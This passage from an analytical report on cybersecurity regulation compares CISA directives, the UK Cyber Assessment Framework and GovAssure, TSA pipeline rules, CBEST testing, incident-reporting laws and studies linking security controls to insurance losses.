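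CISA has some protection against this form of box-ticking. Agencies must tag their exposed machines, confirm a list of their public addresses every quarter and let CISA scan those addresses (CISA, 2026). If a scan reached a supposedly internal server, it would show that the label was wrong. But an address could still be missing from the list, which is the same problem as the clinic's forgotten imaging server.

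### What a list of known attacks leaves out

Somebody has to be attacked before CISA can list a vulnerability, so the catalogue can do little for the first victims. According to CISA figures from 2021, 42% of exploited vulnerabilities were attacked on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days. Mandiant more recently estimated that the first attack comes, on average, a week before the patch. The new directive improves on the catalogue by setting deadlines for some unlisted vulnerabilities, but Wiley Rein points out that the guidance does not deal with flaws that have no patch.

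The table also rates each vulnerability separately. Securin's *SSVC Just Got Teeth* describes two unlisted flaws, one in an exposed web server and one in the login system of an internal Windows network. Each would qualify for a later deadline, but an attacker could use the first to enter the network and the second to take it over. CISA itself had warned in 2021 that such combinations were a reason not to trust severity ratings.

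Even perfect patching would not block most of the ways intruders get in, such as persuading an employee over the phone to give away a password. Patches can still slow down an intruder who got in another way and is trying to reach more machines.

AI makes it riskier to postpone a repair. PHP's maintainers left two flaws unpatched for about two years because they believed nobody could exploit them, and researchers using an AI model then found a way. An agency that puts off a repair until the next upgrade relies on a similar judgement about what attackers can do. CISA changes the deadline when the facts change, but the agency has to notice and may then have only three days to repair a flaw it had planned to leave for months.

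## Rules that state results: the UK Cyber Assessment Framework and attack testing

CISA's directives specify which vulnerability an agency must fix and by when. British rules for essential services instead state the result an organisation must achieve and let it choose how. The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, in force since May 2018, cover services such as hospitals, energy and transport, as well as cloud providers, search engines and online marketplaces. They require "appropriate and proportionate measures" to manage risk and limit disruption, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee (2022), which checks the evidence behind UK regulation. Organisations must also report incidents above a set threshold to their regulator.

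A water company cannot tell from that wording how much security is enough. In 2018 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cybersecurity, introduced the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF), partly to help regulators decide. The NCSC has no regulatory powers, so each regulator chooses whether to use the framework and what level to require.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) designed its *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0* partly to discourage "tick-box exercises". The NCSC avoids a checklist because the right method depends on the organisation. A hospital can restart an office computer overnight to install a patch, but a power station may be unable to stop a control computer for months. A 30-day patching rule would suit the hospital's office but could force the power station to shut down. This fits Coglianese and Lazer's theory, which reserves prescriptive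 rules for firms with similar operations.

Version 4.0 of the framework came out in August 2025. HTN's *Four updates to Cyber Assessment Framework focus on AI cyber risks* (2025) reports that the NCSC wanted to close a "widening gap" between threats and defences. The new version added material on attackers' methods, software maintenance, detection and AI-related risks.

### Four objectives and 41 verdicts

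| Objective | Principles |
|---|---|
| A. Manage security risk | Governance; risk management; asset management; supply chain |
| B. Protect against attack | Policies and procedures; identity and access; data security; system security; resilient networks; staff awareness and training |
| C. Detect security events | Monitoring; threat hunting |
| D. Minimise the impact of incidents | Response and recovery planning; lessons learned |

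The 14 principles are broad, so the NCSC divides them into 41 contributing outcomes, and an assessor judges each one separately. The three outcomes for risk management, for example, are that the organisation has a working process for managing risk, understands who might attack it and how, and has good grounds for trusting its defences.

Each contributing outcome has a table of indicators of good practice, which are short statements that the assessor compares with what the organisation does. The table has columns for "achieved", "not achieved" and sometimes "partially achieved". Normally, an outcome is achieved only if every statement in the "achieved" column is true, and one true statement in the "not achieved" column is enough to fail it. For "partially achieved", every statement in the column must be true and the organisation must gain a real security benefit. The NCSC does not want assessors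 to give credit for "doing something vaguely relevant".

### From indicator to verdict

Suppose a water company pays a contractor to maintain its pumps, and the contractor's engineers log in from their office. The relevant contributing outcome, A4.a, is that the company understands and manages security risks from its suppliers.

| What the assessor finds | Indicators | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers share one login that reaches every pump, and nobody monitors it | One of four "not achieved" statements is true | Not achieved |
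| Each engineer has a separate account limited to one server, and the company knows all its suppliers and has checked their defences against common threats | All seven "partially achieved" statements are true | Partially achieved |
| The company has also prepared for skilled, well-funded attackers who tamper with a supplier's products | All ten "achieved" statements are true | Achieved |

The company fails this indicator because of the shared login, even if its supplier contract contains strict security clauses. The indicator addresses the kind of danger Target faced when thieves got into its network with a contractor's password.

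To reach the middle verdict, the company must restrict the login, know which subcontractors its suppliers use, plan for an incident at a supplier, and have evidence that its suppliers' security is adequate. A small contractor might offer as evidence a certificate from Cyber Essentials, a UK scheme covering basic controls. To reach "achieved", the company would have to consider, for example, who owns the contractor and whether a hostile state could alter the contractor's software before it reached the pumps.

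The assessor sometimes has to use judgment. If the company meets six of the seven "partially achieved" statements and none of the "not achieved" statements is true, the assessor has to decide which verdict fits better. The assessor can also excuse a missing indicator if the company has protected itself in another way.

### Who sets the pass mark

The framework has no overall pass mark. A regulator sets one by choosing a profile, which lists the verdict an organisation needs on each contributing outcome that applies. A profile can start from the attackers the organisation should be able to withstand. A regulator concerned mainly about common criminals might accept "partially achieved" for the water company's suppliers. If it expected attacks by a foreign state, it might demand "achieved", and the company would fall short on the same evidence.

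All 41 outcomes are conditions inside an organisation, not security events such as intrusions and outages. The water company could achieve all 41 and still lose control of its pumps, or achieve none and go years without an attack. The NCSC treats a clean record as poor evidence, so an organisation that assumes its defences work because it knows of no problems gets "not achieved" for assurance.

Some of the conditions are procedures, such as regular board discussions of security, so the framework combines outcome-based and process-based rules. It still penalises some of the habits that critics blamed on FISMA. An organisation that takes controls from a catalogue without considering what they contribute to its security gets "not achieved" for risk management.

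### What the reviews of the NIS Regulations found

The UK government has reviewed the NIS Regulations twice. Its page *NIS Directive and NIS Regulations 2018* summarises the May 2020 review, which found that organisations were taking security measures because of the rules. It was too early to judge the long-term impact, but the government expected these measures to be reducing risk. This is plausible, but a count of measures taken cannot show whether attackers succeeded less often.

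The 2022 review concluded that the regulations "are largely working successfully", according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Is the NIS regime working?* The review also recommended amending them. The Regulatory Policy Committee judged the review's evidence proportionate and sufficient to show that the regulations were meeting their key objectives. Those objectives concern levels of security, but neither review had a comparable group of essential services outside the rules to help judge the regulations' effect.

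### GovAssure and the end of unchecked self-assessment

Better evidence about the framework comes from the government's use of it on its own computers. In 2018 the Cabinet Office's Government Security Group set minimum cyber security standards for departments. Each department assessed itself every year, without independent checks. From these self-assessments, the group estimated that 25% of government organisations met the standards in 2022. *Government cyber resilience* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, called the data behind that estimate limited and subjective.

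In April 2023 the group replaced these self-assessments with GovAssure, a yearly scheme that uses the CAF. It has five stages:

1. A department describes its work, the threats it faces and its essential services.
2. It identifies the critical systems behind those services, chooses which to assess, and agrees on a "baseline" or "enhanced" profile for them with the Government Security Group.
3. It assesses each system itself and collects the evidence.
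4. An independent assessor reviews the self-assessment and the evidence.
5. The assessor reports and makes recommendations, and the department agrees on an improvement plan with the group.

The UK Government's sample assessor's report, *Independent Assurance Review Report* (2026), shows how much detail the scheme calls for. It covers one test system at a fictional "Ministry of Ministries" in 55 pages, with a review of the contributing outcomes and a full table of risks and recommendations.

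In the first year, to July 2024, 35 organisations assessed 72 systems, and independent assessors reviewed 58 of them. The National Audit Office reports that departments, especially the less mature ones, had "largely overestimated" their resilience. Self-assessment was therefore least reliable where security was weakest. This finding is more reliable than any comparison with the old 25% estimate, which counted whole organisations against a different standard.

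The overestimates may have been honest. The assessors found low maturity in asset management, protective monitoring and response planning across departments. A department with a poor inventory cannot report on a server it has forgotten, and one with poor monitoring may believe it has had no intrusions because it did not notice any. In April 2024 the Government Security Group told ministers that the cyber risk to government was extremely high. Vincent Devine, the government's chief security officer, later told MPs that officials had been "probably unrealistic in relying upon self-assessment", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government under-prepared for catastrophic cyber attack, hears PAC*.

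### What GovAssure missed, and what happened next

Departments chose which systems to put forward, so the 58 systems were not a random sample. Most departments assessed between one and three. The Government Security Group believed the 58 were a small proportion of the government's critical systems, but had not tried to count the rest.

GovAssure also left out legacy systems (outdated technology still in use) because many of the recommended controls would not apply to them. Departments reported at least 228 such systems in March 2024 and rated 63 as having a high likelihood and impact of failure or attack. These systems often have known vulnerabilities and no supplier to fix them, and an attacker can use one to reach the rest of a network. The exclusion resembles the scoping problem in PCI DSS. GovAssure could instead have assessed whether departments had isolated their legacy systems, which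 is possible even when nobody can patch them.

Better measurement also did not lead quickly to repairs. The group had agreed improvement plans with departments by August 2024, but by November it had not asked for a progress report. Departments could not confirm that the plans had full funding until the government finished its 2025 spending review, and some had already cut back their security programmes to pay for other priorities. The group mostly offered guidance and support rather than orders, so a department with a poor verdict faced little immediate pressure to act. OPM's inspector general had met a similar problem ten years earlier.

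The government has since changed course. Its *Government Cyber Action Plan*, published in January 2026, says GovAssure gave the first objective picture of resilience across government systems. It also says the government cannot meet its target of making all public bodies resilient to known attack methods by 2030, and estimates that 28% of the government's technology is legacy. The plan promises mandatory requirements, clearer accountability and more than £210 million for central support.

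This is some evidence that independent assessment can change policy, though a run of damaging attacks also pushed ministers to act. It is not evidence that the systems have become safer. A senior official in the new Government Cyber Unit told a House of Lords committee that the public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience" (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*).

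### Can assessors judge conditions consistently?

The NCSC describes assessment as "primarily a matter of expert judgement", and experts are scarce. In 2023–24, one in three cyber security posts in central government was vacant or filled by a temporary worker. In several departments, more than half of the security posts were vacant, and the National Audit Office found that these gaps stopped core assurance work from running effectively. An inexperienced assessor can confirm that the water company logs its contractor's logins, but may not notice that the logs omit the connection an attacker would choose.

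Independent reviewers can catch some of these mistakes, and officials hope automation will reduce the work. But the reviewers start from the department's own description of the system, so they can reject a weak claim more easily than they can find a computer the department left out.

Skilled assessors may also disagree. To reach "achieved" on suppliers, an organisation needs a "deep understanding" of its supply chain, and two experts could reasonably differ on what counts as deep. If they agree on 95% of the 41 contributing outcomes, they will still differ on about two, and either disagreement could determine whether the organisation meets its profile. Assessors face the same difficulty under PCI DSS's customised approach.

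Regulators can narrow the disagreement by publishing interpretations for their own sectors, which the NCSC allows. If reports give reasons for each verdict, other experts can also challenge the verdicts. The government could measure how consistent the verdicts are by having two teams assess the same system without seeing each other's work, much like the back-checks in Gujarat.

More precise indicators would also make verdicts more consistent, but organisations could then work through them as a checklist. Version 4.0 added 108 indicators, according to *Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) v4.0 Explained* (Hudson, 2025). An "achieved" verdict normally requires every statement in the column to be true, so a busy manager has good reason to treat the column as a list of jobs. Auditors already worked this way with the standards that Stevens and colleagues studied.

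The NCSC says the indicators are examples to inform an expert, and may not cover everything or apply word for word. This lets a good assessor use common sense. However, assessors have to justify departing from the indicators but not following them, so in practice the framework will probably drift towards a checklist. How much harm this does depends on what the checklist covers. Even a mechanical check of whether anyone monitors a contractor's access is more useful than counting signed accreditation letters.

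### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025 to extend and strengthen the NIS Regulations. The law firm Kennedys' *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)* lists the additions:

- data centres;
- managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT;
- suppliers that regulators designate as critical;
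- large load controllers, which manage electricity use by devices such as car chargers.

If a regulator designated the water company's contractor as critical, it could impose duties on the contractor directly. At present the regulator has to rely on the water company to manage the risk from the contractor through their contract.

Organisations would have to notify their regulator within 24 hours of learning about a qualifying incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The NCSC would also receive the notifications. The duty would extend to significant security incidents that have not yet disrupted a service, such as when an intruder has gained access to the pump controls but not used them. Data centres and digital and managed service providers would also have to tell any customers the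 incident had probably harmed. As introduced, the Bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for the most serious breaches.

In October 2026 the government proposed an amendment to the Bill to help officials learn from AI-related security incidents, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports. The same month, the House of Lords defeated the government in a vote calling for regular reviews of whether the law was fit for purpose. Such reviews would matter for an outcome-based regime because somebody has to check whether organisations that meet the required conditions suffer less harm.

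The Bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords will examine the Commons' changes on 7 December. In November, a Lords committee said the Bill would provide useful baseline requirements but its scope was limited. Most of the public sector falls outside the Bill, although the government has promised to hold public bodies to equivalent standards.

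### US pipelines: from prescribed steps to approved plans

US pipeline regulators tried prescriptive rules before adopting outcome-based ones. In May 2021, criminals encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for about five days as a precaution, although there was no sign that the criminals had reached the computers that ran it.

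The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which regulates pipeline security as well as airport security, responded in July 2021 by ordering operators to take a list of specific steps. Operators objected that measures designed for office computers could disrupt control systems that run around the clock. In July 2022 TSA replaced the list with Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02C, which requires four results:

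- the pipeline's control systems can keep running safely if the office network is compromised, and vice versa;
- unauthorised people cannot get into critical systems;
- the operator can detect and respond to threats;
- the operator patches critical systems in good time, according to risk.

The requirement to keep running addresses what went wrong at Colonial. An operator could meet it by separating the two networks and rehearsing how to deliver fuel while the billing system is down.

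TSA requires each operator to write a plan explaining how it will achieve the required results. Once TSA approves the plan, its inspectors can enforce it. For example, an operator that cannot restart its pump controllers at will might propose to patch them at every quarterly shutdown, with extra monitoring in between. If TSA agrees, the operator must keep to that timetable. Inspectors can then check something definite, which is not always possible with the CAF's indicators.

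This arrangement needs officials who know enough to reject a weak plan, and US meat inspectors did not. A 2023 update also required operators to assess at least 30% of their measures each year and all of them within three years. The new approach probably produced rules that suited pipelines better, but its effect on attacks is hard to measure because TSA moved all the operators it regulated at once.

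### CBEST: hiring people to attack the bank

A CAF assessor can examine a bank's monitoring arrangements without learning whether its staff would notice a careful intruder. The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014 to test this at important financial firms. A test runs roughly as follows:

1. The firm and its regulators agree which services matter most, such as sending payments.
2. A threat intelligence company studies who might attack those services and how, and writes realistic scenarios.
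3. A team of testers carries out the scenarios on the firm's live systems. Only a small group inside the firm knows about the test, so its defenders react as they would to real criminals.
4. The testers report how far they got and what the defenders noticed, and the firm agrees on repairs with its regulators.

The CAF also expects organisations to work out the steps an attacker would take, and in a CBEST test, testers try such steps. Suppose they trick a bank employee into revealing a password, use it to reach the payment system on the fourth day, and trigger an alert that nobody reads until the ninth day. The bank learns that its password controls, network separation and monitoring failed together, even if each had looked adequate when assessed separately.

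CBEST has no pass mark, which gives firms less reason to hide what the testers find. Firms still have the usual conflict of interest of hiring and paying the accredited companies that test them, but the regulators follow the test and see the results. The Bank's published summaries have repeatedly described basic weaknesses, including poor password practices, excessive access rights and badly configured or unpatched systems. Since CBEST covers large firms under close supervision, these findings suggest even well-funded organisations with extensive controls on paper can have gaps an attacker could use.

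A successful attack by testers proves that a route exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that there is none. Testers have to meet a deadline, obey the law and avoid damaging live services, while a foreign intelligence service can wait a year for a better opportunity. Testers might also find only three of 20 workable routes to a bank's payment system, and repairing only those three would leave 17. The bank gains more by fixing a cause the routes share, such as administrator passwords that work on too many machines.

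The tests are expensive and need scarce specialists, so they suit large banks better than small water companies. The European Central Bank published a similar scheme, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required selected financial firms to undergo such tests, normally at least every three years.

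## Why data on security outcomes are scarce, and how that favoured process rules

A CBEST test can show the Bank of England that an attacker could reach a bank's payment system, but not whether the tested firms lose less to attackers than they would have without the scheme. Most regulators lack this kind of information. Card fraud is an exception, because somebody has to pay for each fraudulent purchase and therefore counts it. Counts of other intrusions are incomplete, and even a complete count would be hard to interpret.

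### Rare events need large samples

The NCSC has good reason to treat a clean record as poor evidence, because serious incidents are rare at any one firm. A firm with a 2% chance of an incident each year has an 82% chance of going ten years without one. If a new rule cut the yearly risk to 1%, that chance would rise to 90%, and nobody could detect the difference from the firm's own history. Even a careless firm with a 10% yearly risk has a 35% chance of ten clean years.

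A regulator could compare groups of firms instead. Suppose 2% of firms suffer a serious incident each year without a rule (p₁) and 1% with it (p₂). Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect where there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which they call 80% power. The number of firms they need in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

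The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With these rates, n is about 2,300, so the study needs 4,600 firms in all. The table shows how the number changes with other invented rates.

| What the regulator measures | Without the rule | With the rule | Firms needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| Serious incidents, half of them unrecorded | 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
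| Serious incidents, if the rule prevents only a quarter | 2% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| Firms that patch late | 50% | 25% | 55 |

Few regulators supervise thousands of similar firms, and even fewer could exempt half of them from a rule to compare the results. With 200 firms in each group, a regulator would expect four incidents without the rule and two with it. Even though the rule halved the risk, there would be about a 27% chance that the regulated group had at least as many incidents as the exempt group. Following 230 firms in each group for ten years would produce as many yearly observations as the full study, but attackers' methods would change during that time, and the rule probably would too.

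The last row shows why officials find controls much easier to study than incidents. A regulator with 110 firms could detect a large improvement in patching within a year, but would still have to assume that the patching prevented break-ins.

### Incidents that nobody counts

A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. In late March 2020, intruders began to spread malicious code through updates to Orion, a network management product made by SolarWinds, and nobody discovered the campaign until December. *Counting the costs*, a proposal from the Atlantic Council think tank to measure cybersecurity by the harm that incidents cause, calls such cases silent failures and concludes that any count of incidents will be incomplete.

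Better detection can also hide a real improvement. Suppose a rule halves the true incident rate from 2% to 1%, but also requires monitoring that raises the share of incidents that firms notice and report from 40% to 80%. The recorded rate is 0.8% before and after, so the rule appears to have done nothing. The State Department's rising incident count under iPost was ambiguous for the same reason.

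Estimates of losses vary even more than counts of incidents. The Atlantic Council found published figures for 2022 ranging from about $5 billion to $8.4 trillion. The lower figure was for reported losses and came from the International Monetary Fund, while the higher was cited by a White House official as the worldwide cost of cybercrime. The FBI's figure for the United States alone was $10.3 billion, about twice the Fund's. These sources define incidents differently, and only the Fund and the FBI seem to have relied entirely on confirmed cases.

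A few huge cases also dominate the totals. One researcher listed 25 incidents that each cost at least $800 million across several firms. The average was $14.8 billion, and the worst cost $66 billion, or about 18% of the total. The list left out the SolarWinds campaign, where the response alone cost $100 billion by one estimate. Including it would raise the average to about $18 billion. So even if a rule prevented hundreds of ordinary incidents in a year, total losses could still rise because of one disaster it was never meant to stop.

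Attackers also change targets, as card thieves did when chip terminals spread, so a regulator responsible for one sector may see a success while total harm is unchanged. After the US government stepped up operations against ransomware gangs, Microsoft's data appeared to show attacks on its customers nearly tripling. The available data cannot show whether the operations prevented an even larger rise or merely pushed the gangs towards other victims.

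### Lawyers who advise against written reports

After a breach, specialist investigators often work out how the intruders got in and what would have stopped them. Regulators could learn a great deal from these findings. But in the United States, people suing the firm can demand relevant documents, including an investigator's report. Firms therefore often have a lawyer hire the investigators, so that they can argue that the findings are part of confidential legal advice.

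*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) draws on 69 interviews about this arrangement with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), a companion article by three of the same researchers, reports that about half of 23 breach lawyers normally told investigators not to write a final report, and none always encouraged one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

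Written reports on breaches became less common after a federal court refused in 2020 to treat a report on a breach at the bank Capital One as confidential. One lawyer said that about 75% of cases produced a written report before the ruling, and that at most 25% do now. When investigators do write reports, lawyers often edit them. A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want a report to describe a server as vulnerable.

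Insurers and regulators mostly get answers by telephone. One of the largest US cyber insurers saw an investigator's report in fewer than 5% of claims. A broker said lawyers showed insurers slides but would not let them keep copies or take photographs. One regulator had largely stopped asking whether a report existed because the answer was usually no.

The few reports that exist are also a biased sample. Several lawyers said they were less likely to want a report if the firm's security had been very poor, and more likely if it had been robust. As an invented example, suppose 80 of 100 breached firms had ignored a known vulnerability. If lawyers allow reports at 5% of those firms and 40% of the other 20, there will be four reports on the first group and eight on the second. A researcher who read all 12 would conclude that a third of breached firms had ignored a known vulnerability, when 80%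 had.

Interviews cannot establish how common these practices are, and the participants were volunteers talking mainly about the United States. But lawyers, investigators and insurers described much the same practice despite their different interests, and the interviews covered 70% of the law firms that worked with more than two of the cyber insurers in the study. Most of the lawyers thought clients were just as likely to follow spoken advice as written advice, but many investigators disagreed. Even if the lawyers are right, spoken advice to one client does not help other firms with the same weakness.

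### Rules that officials could verify

A regulator that cannot see security outcomes can still check whether a firm has a security plan, a responsible manager and records of staff training. In 2010, the researcher Tyler Moore observed that banking regulations imposed organisational requirements instead of technical prescriptions, which made compliance easier to verify and the rules less dependent on fast-changing technology (quoted in Woods and Seymour, 2024, *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*).

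Password rules show how quickly technical requirements can become outdated. NIST once recommended complicated passwords and the regular changes that the IRS tax standard required. According to the Atlantic Council, people responded by reusing old passwords and adding endings such as "123!", and attackers learned to guess these habits. A rule that required a particular mix of characters had to be rewritten, but one that required firms to review their login controls every year against current attacks could stay, though it would help only if firms did the review well.

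Scarce data were probably only one reason for choosing process-based rules, since Coglianese and Lazer's theory also favours them where firms differ widely. The lack of data also seems to have shaped how governments judge their own work. When GAO criticised the 2023 US cybersecurity strategy for having no measures of results, the White House's cyber office replied that such measures "do not currently exist" in the field. The strategy's implementation plan tracked whether agencies had carried out the proposed policies and had a budget for them. OMB had similarly counted accreditation letters.

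Choosing process rules reinforces that choice, because officials who check plans and training records collect data about plans and training. When they revise the rules, they know how many firms complied but not how many avoided an intrusion. Slides from CyBOK, a British-funded project that organises knowledge about cybersecurity, make the related criticism that security frameworks emphasise the process of managing security without explicit regard to losses or the likelihood of attack.

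### The view that scarcity is a policy choice

Inflation and unemployment are also hard to measure, but governments built statistical agencies to do it. The US has 13 main statistical agencies, covering subjects from farming to public health, but none is dedicated to cybersecurity. On this view, the lack of outcome data that officials complain about is the result of their own decisions. Courts and legislators wrote the confidentiality rules that discourage reports, and legislators decided how much a breached firm must disclose.

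This argument is convincing for common incidents. At least four million US firms had cyber insurance in 2020, according to Woods and colleagues. If 2% of them suffered a serious incident each year, there would be at least 80,000 cases a year, many more than the sample-size example requires. The main obstacle would then be that nobody collects these cases in one place, with consistent definitions and a record of each firm's controls.

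The argument is less convincing for espionage and catastrophes. No reporting law can make a firm disclose a theft it has not noticed, and statisticians cannot learn much about disasters from a short history in which luck played a large part. The security researcher Dan Geer has described how small changes to malware from 2001 could have let it block emergency calls across the United States. A regulator counting only actual harm that year would not have recorded this near miss.

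### What notification laws and insurers can supply

Every US state requires firms to notify people when certain personal data leak. Researchers have used these laws to test whether notification reduces identity theft. But the laws require few details about the cause of a breach, and a ransomware attack that exposes no personal information may not trigger them. Listed companies must also report material incidents to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In early 2025, the Atlantic Council counted nearly 200 incident reports by these companies, including voluntary ones, and only seven estimated the cost.

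Costs can be hard to find even when companies report them. When a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world in 2024, Delta Air Lines disclosed a loss of at least $500 million under a heading that companies don't generally use for cyber incidents. An insurance firm estimated a loss of $860 million for all the airlines it covered, which is plausible only if Delta lost far more than its competitors.

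Insurers have better records of loss, because a claim normally means the incident cost somebody money. A 2021 academic review concluded that the existing evidence could not show which security measures reduce harm. Three years later, Woods and Seymour ranked some measures, largely because 11 of the 18 studies they included came from industry, and many of those were based on insurance claims.

Claims data also have gaps. Insurers have data only on their customers, and a claim records only the losses the policy covers, which may be much less than the total damage. Many insurers measure a customer's security by scanning its systems from the internet or using a questionnaire, so they know little about its internal network. Without the investigators' reports, they also often cannot tell which control failed. The published studies do not always state their sample sizes, which makes them hard for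 outsiders to check.

### A statistics bureau and a measure of harm

In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to advise on national cyber strategy, proposed a Bureau of Cyber Statistics. The bureau could set standard definitions, protect firms' identities and publish the same statistics every year. Security companies have little reason to do any of this. The bureau could also collect records from the insurers and investigators who handle thousands of incidents. But it would need legal power to demand those records, and it could not collect findings that lawyers had stopped investigators from writing down.

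The Atlantic Council suggests expanding the Office of Homeland Security Statistics, which already had plans to report on incidents at federal agencies. The office would combine reports from the many separate federal and state schemes. This would be quicker than founding a new bureau, but the office's department also runs security programmes, and the office may find it awkward to publish figures showing that those programmes failed.

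The proposal's main idea is to measure harm, which it divides into financial loss, physical harm, disruption and compromised information. It treats the number of vulnerabilities, the speed of patching and even the number of incidents as attributes of the system that matter only because they may lead to harm. For example, between 2015 and 2022, one type of memory flaw fell from about 50% to 15% of the memory-safety vulnerabilities Microsoft patched, while most other types increased. These figures show that Microsoft had reduced that flaw, but they don't measure whether its customers suffered less harm.

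Total losses may also rise simply because more people and businesses are online, so fraud against individuals should be measured per person, and ransom payments by businesses perhaps relative to the size of the economy. A 2015 study adjusted cybercrime figures for the growth of the internet and found that most were improving or at least not getting worse.

Measuring harm would help a government decide how much to spend on security, but it would be less useful for judging a particular rule, because a fall in national losses could have many causes. The Atlantic Council accepts that data on firms' controls are still needed.

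### CIRCIA and its unfinished rule

The largest US attempt to collect the missing data is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It will require covered organisations in sectors such as energy and health care to tell CISA about a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The duty does not apply until CISA's final rule takes effect.

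| Date | Progress of the rule |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | CIRCIA becomes law |
| April 2024 | CISA publishes a proposed rule |
| October 2025 | CISA misses the legal deadline for the final rule |
| June 2026 | CISA holds further public meetings, after a funding lapse had delayed them |
| 1 October 2026 | The final rule goes to the White House for review |
| 10 November 2026 | The review is still pending |

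CISA had planned to finish its incident reporting rule by May 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026*, 2025), and then by September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). Many comments on the proposal asked for a narrower scope, less work and a better fit with other reporting rules (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). The final text is not public, and it is unclear how far CISA has changed the proposal (Wiley Rein, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

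The 72-hour limit suits CISA's aim of warning other potential victims, but three days is too soon to know how much harm an incident did. The proposed rule required firms to update their reports. The Atlantic Council wants at least one update to include a revised estimate of the harm and explain how the firm calculated it. Officials will also have to interpret the first few years of data carefully, because the number of reports will jump when reporting becomes compulsory, whether or not attacks increase.

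CIRCIA's reports would cover only firms that had incidents, as do investigations of breaches like Target's. For example, 60% of the reports might come from firms without a second proof of identity at login. That would suggest a serious weakness if 20% of all covered firms lacked this check, but no particular weakness if 60% did. CISA could estimate the overall share by surveying a random sample of covered firms each year.

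Firms will also remain reluctant to record why an incident happened as long as people can use the record to sue them. Schwarcz and colleagues propose making incident investigations confidential whether or not a lawyer runs them, and requiring breached firms to disclose specific evidence and analysis in return. Woods and colleagues also raise the possibility of publicly funded investigations, like those the US government conducts after plane crashes. These would suit a few major cases better than thousands of routine ones. For routine cases, confidentiality must come with the duty to disclose, because confidentiality alone would make it harder for customers to hold a careless firm to account.

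## What studies show about controls, rules and actual losses

Despite the gaps in the data, researchers have linked some security measures to losses, mostly using insurance claims, hospital breaches and identity theft complaints. It is easier to find out whether firms with a certain control lose less than whether requiring it would reduce losses, because firms that choose a control may use it better than firms that have to adopt it.

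### Which controls go with fewer losses

Woods and Seymour's *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* extracted results for 128 variables from 18 studies of real organisations facing real attackers. Each study compared organisations' controls with an outcome such as an insurance claim or an infected network. The studies measured effects in different ways, so the review looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top.

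A small attack surface ranked first. The attack surface is everything an attacker can reach, and an organisation can shrink it by closing unused network ports or switching off risky services. But part of it depends on the organisation's size. In one study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Dozens of security indicators together explained only another 3%. A regulator that ranked firms by their number of incidents might therefore mostly be ranking them by size.

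Fast patching came second. The insurer Coalition found that customers with at least one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim. Customers running software that its maker no longer supported had 3.69 times the odds of making one.

The insurance broker Marsh asked firms about 11 controls and compared their answers with their claims. For each control, it calculated the share of firms that made a claim, then divided the share among firms without the control by the share among firms with it.

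| Control | Marsh's ratio | Fewer claims among firms with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening (locking down systems' settings) | 5.58 | 82% |
| Tight management of administrator accounts | 2.92 | 66% |
| Monitoring of computers and other devices | 2.23 | 55% |
| Staff training | 1.76 | 43% |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 | 31% |

Marsh tested each control separately. A firm that hardens its systems probably also patches quickly and monitors its network, so some of the 82% may be due to those other practices.

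### The puzzle of multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) had the weakest result of the 11 controls Marsh studied. Yet a study of Microsoft accounts found it reduced the risk of compromise by 99%. At Google, checks using a person's own device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing and 76% of targeted attacks.

Woods and Seymour suggest that firms may apply the control unevenly, leaving some accounts without it. Marsh's clients may also be large firms that face more skilled attackers. But the two results may not conflict, because one is for compromised accounts and the other is for insurance claims. If 31% of claims began with a stolen login, a control that stopped 99% of those break-ins would reduce all claims by about 31%, the reduction Marsh found.

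Another result shows that such comparisons can mislead. Among organisations hit by ransomware, 69% of those with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A login check does not help restore encrypted files, so the organisations that had it were probably better run in general and therefore better prepared to recover.

### Having a control and running it well

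Woods and Seymour conclude in their review that how an organisation runs a control matters more than whether it has one. Target, for example, had a system that detected the thieves' malware, but its security staff did not stop the theft. They also conclude that laws requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk, and they favour help such as CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

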